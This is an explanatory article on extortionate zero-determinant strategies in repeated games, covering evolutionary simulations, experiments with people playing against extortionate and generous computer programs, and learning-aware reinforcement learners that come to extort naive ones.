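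In populations of 100 players with one mutation in 10,000 updates, payoffs stayed low in many prisoner's dilemmas. With 1,000 players and one mutation in 100 updates, populations of memory-one players reached the highest possible average payoff in every prisoner's dilemma, stag hunt and harmony game. In most snowdrift games, players had to remember two rounds for the population to reach that maximum. Populations with two-round memory reached it in all four kinds of game.

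Snowdrift games are difficult because the best outcome is often to take turns. Two memory-one players can swap roles every round or hold them for a long time before swapping. Holding does slightly better against random strategies, so populations move towards it. Less efficient kinds of holding then take over, and players who swap every round can no longer invade. Populations that started with swapping reached the best outcome even with memory one, so suitable strategies exist, but evolution tends not to reach them.

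According to Nowak, population size matters because cooperation usually collapses when reciprocators drift into being too lenient. This drift is slower in a large population with frequent mutation, because many different reciprocal strategies coexist there. In a small population, the same mutation rate makes cooperation less stable.

### Does extortion "dominate"?

Press and Dyson's title refers to strategies that "dominate any evolutionary opponent". Extortion is not dominant in the game-theoretic sense, which requires a strategy to do at least as well as any alternative against every opponent. Against tit-for-tat, an extortioner gets 1 a round but would get 3 by cooperating. Adami and Hintze objected that beating one's opponent is not enough, because a strategy that does badly against copies of itself won't last. Results since 2012 support their objection for populations, except very small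 ones.

But Press and Dyson were making a narrower claim. They acknowledge using "evolutionary" loosely, for a single Y who adjusts his strategy to raise his own score. No such Y can outscore an extortioner in the standard game, and Chen and Zinger proved that his adjustments will take him to the end of her line, where both players' scores are highest. The claim holds if "dominate" means outscoring this one opponent, provided X keeps her strategy fixed or changes it more slowly than Y changes his.

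### People against extortionate programs

Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014), in *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner’s dilemma*, tested whether people behave like Press and Dyson's learner. Sixty first-year biology students in Kiel and Hamburg each played 60 rounds against a computer program. They did not know how long the game would last or that the opponent was a program. The payoffs were 50, 30, 10 and 0 cents, a tenth of a euro for each point in the usual game. Each program used one of four zero-determinant strategies:

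| Program | Slope | Students | Program's payoff if the student always cooperates | Program's actual payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly extortionate | 3 | 16 | 37.3 cents | 19.2 cents |
| Mildly extortionate | 1.5 | 14 | 33.1 cents | 20.8 cents |
| Mildly generous | 1.5 | 14 | 30 cents | 23.5 cents |
| Strongly generous | 3 | 16 | 30 cents | 23.7 cents |

The extortionate programs outscored their student opponents and the generous ones scored less than theirs, with payoffs close to the predicted lines even though the game had only 60 rounds. But the generous programs earned over 18% more than the extortionate programs, because students cooperated with them in 68% of rounds, compared with 34% for the extortionate ones. Based on total earnings, students averaged about 13 cents a round against strong extortion and 28 cents against strong generosity.

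The gap in cooperation widened during the game. Against generous programs, cooperation rose from 53% in the first ten rounds to 76% in the last ten. Against extortionate ones, cooperation went from 30% to 40%, an increase too small to rule out chance. In the last ten rounds, a third of the students facing extortion never cooperated, and fewer than one in seven always did.

A student who cooperated 10 percentage points less often against strong extortion lost 1.1 cents a round and cost the program 2.9 cents. Hilbe and colleagues call this costly punishment. It would be hard to demonstrate with two human players, because someone who defects against an opponent whose strategy is unknown may be choosing the best reply. Here the experimenters knew that cooperating always paid more.

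Too little time to learn would not by itself explain the difference in results between the programs, which were equally complicated and offered similar rewards for cooperation. A concern for fairness would explain it, because the most profitable behaviour leads to equal payoffs with a generous program but to the most unequal payoffs with an extortionate one. More than half of the participants said afterwards that equality had influenced their decisions.

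The students may not have recognised the extortion, since a single selfish move does not reveal it. They cooperated in 81% of rounds after the program had cooperated and in 22% after it had defected, and this habit is enough to hurt an extortioner, who defects often. Individual students also behaved very differently from one another. *Dynamics of Human Cooperation in Economic Games* (2015) raises the possibility that early experiences with an opponent who randomises might push one learner towards cooperation and another away from it.

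### When extortion pays

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2016), in *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, repeated the experiment with two changes. They used the strongly extortionate and strongly generous programs from the German study, but half of their 256 students in Zhejiang, China, knew they were playing a fixed computer program, while the others heard only that they had a fixed opponent. Half of the students played 500 rounds instead of 60. After the 60th or 500th round, the game had a 10% chance of ending each round, so nobody could plan a last defection. Combining these conditions gave eight groups of 32 students.

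| | Students knew it was a program | Students did not know |
|---|---|---|
| 60 rounds | No clear difference | Generous program earned more |
| 500 rounds | Extortionate program earned more | Generous program earned more |

In the long games against a known program, the extortionate program averaged 2.94 points a round and the generous one 2.26. Half of the extortionate programs averaged more than 3, which no generous program can do. The linear payoff relations that the programs enforce imply that students averaged about 1.65 points against extortion and 2.75 against generosity. Students cooperated about equally often with the extortionate and generous programs, in 68% and 65% of rounds respectively. Against extortion, their cooperation rose from 56% in the first hundred rounds to 76% in the last hundred, and the extortionate program averaged 3.13 points in the last 60 rounds.

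Neither change was enough on its own. In long games against an unidentified opponent, cooperation with the extortioner declined over time. Wang and colleagues argue that people demand less fairness from a machine than from a person, and that they need many rounds to work out a strategy that randomises. The results also fit Press and Dyson's reading of extortion as an ultimatum, because refusing makes sense only if the opponent might give in, and a fixed program can't. The experiment does not separate these explanations. Wang and colleagues leave open whether people would treat a stubborn human the same way, and they note that some students never became more cooperative, even after hundreds of rounds.

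The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest, because generosity again outperformed extortion when Wang and colleagues copied the German study's conditions of 60 rounds and an unidentified opponent.

### People who extort each other

Experimenters write the extortionate strategies that programs follow, but other experiments have tested whether people choose such strategies themselves. *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff* reports that people do try to extort, but succeed only in games where extortion is part of a Nash equilibrium. In other games, their attempts made cooperation break down.

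Power and outside rewards also affect extortion. In *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment*, one member of each group could have a co-player replaced, which made it risky for co-players to resist extortion. Thirteen of the 29 players with this power became extortioners, cooperating in 37% of rounds while their co-players cooperated in 59%. The extortioners earned 27.1 cents a round and their co-players 16.1, while powerful players who did not extort earned 22.1.

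In *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain*, pairs played 49 rounds, and in some groups a player could win a 10-euro bonus for outscoring their partner. Players who behaved like extortioners earned less from the game itself than generous players in groups without a bonus, because their partners often defected in response. The bonus more than made up for this, and the extortioners did not become more cooperative when their partners punished them. *Humans choose representatives who enforce cooperation in social dilemmas through extortion* describes a similar incentive in groups that elect representatives. Voters tended to choose representatives who got other groups to contribute while contributing less themselves.

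### Learning programs

Reinforcement learners are programs that adjust their strategy according to the rewards they receive, much like Press and Dyson's player Y. Dimou and McAvoy point out that when each program pursues only its own payoff in a repeated game, the programs tend to reach inefficient equilibria. This is one reason to ask whether a player could improve the outcome by shaping the other's incentives.

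In the usual set-up, as Liu and colleagues describe it, a controller follows a payoff-control strategy chosen in advance while the opponent learns. According to the earlier work they summarise, the controller can steer a self-optimising opponent to mutual cooperation or to any other feasible equilibrium she prefers. In their own model, both players keep their strategies fixed, so it doesn't test how a learner responds.

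*Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (2024) let the controller learn too, in a donation game with a cost of 1 and a benefit of 2. It trained programs that take into account how their moves affect what the opponent learns, and paired them with naive learners that ignore this. The learning-aware programs came to extort the naive ones, getting them to cooperate on unequal terms. Their strategies were close to Press and Dyson's extortionate ones, though nobody had built these in.

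The outcome changed when learning-aware programs also played against one another. They quickly learned to shape naive learners, but at first they rarely opened with cooperation, because extorting a naive learner does not require it. Opening with cooperation is advantageous between two learning-aware programs, since neither defects unconditionally any more. The probability that they opened with cooperation rose gradually, and then play between them shifted abruptly to full cooperation.
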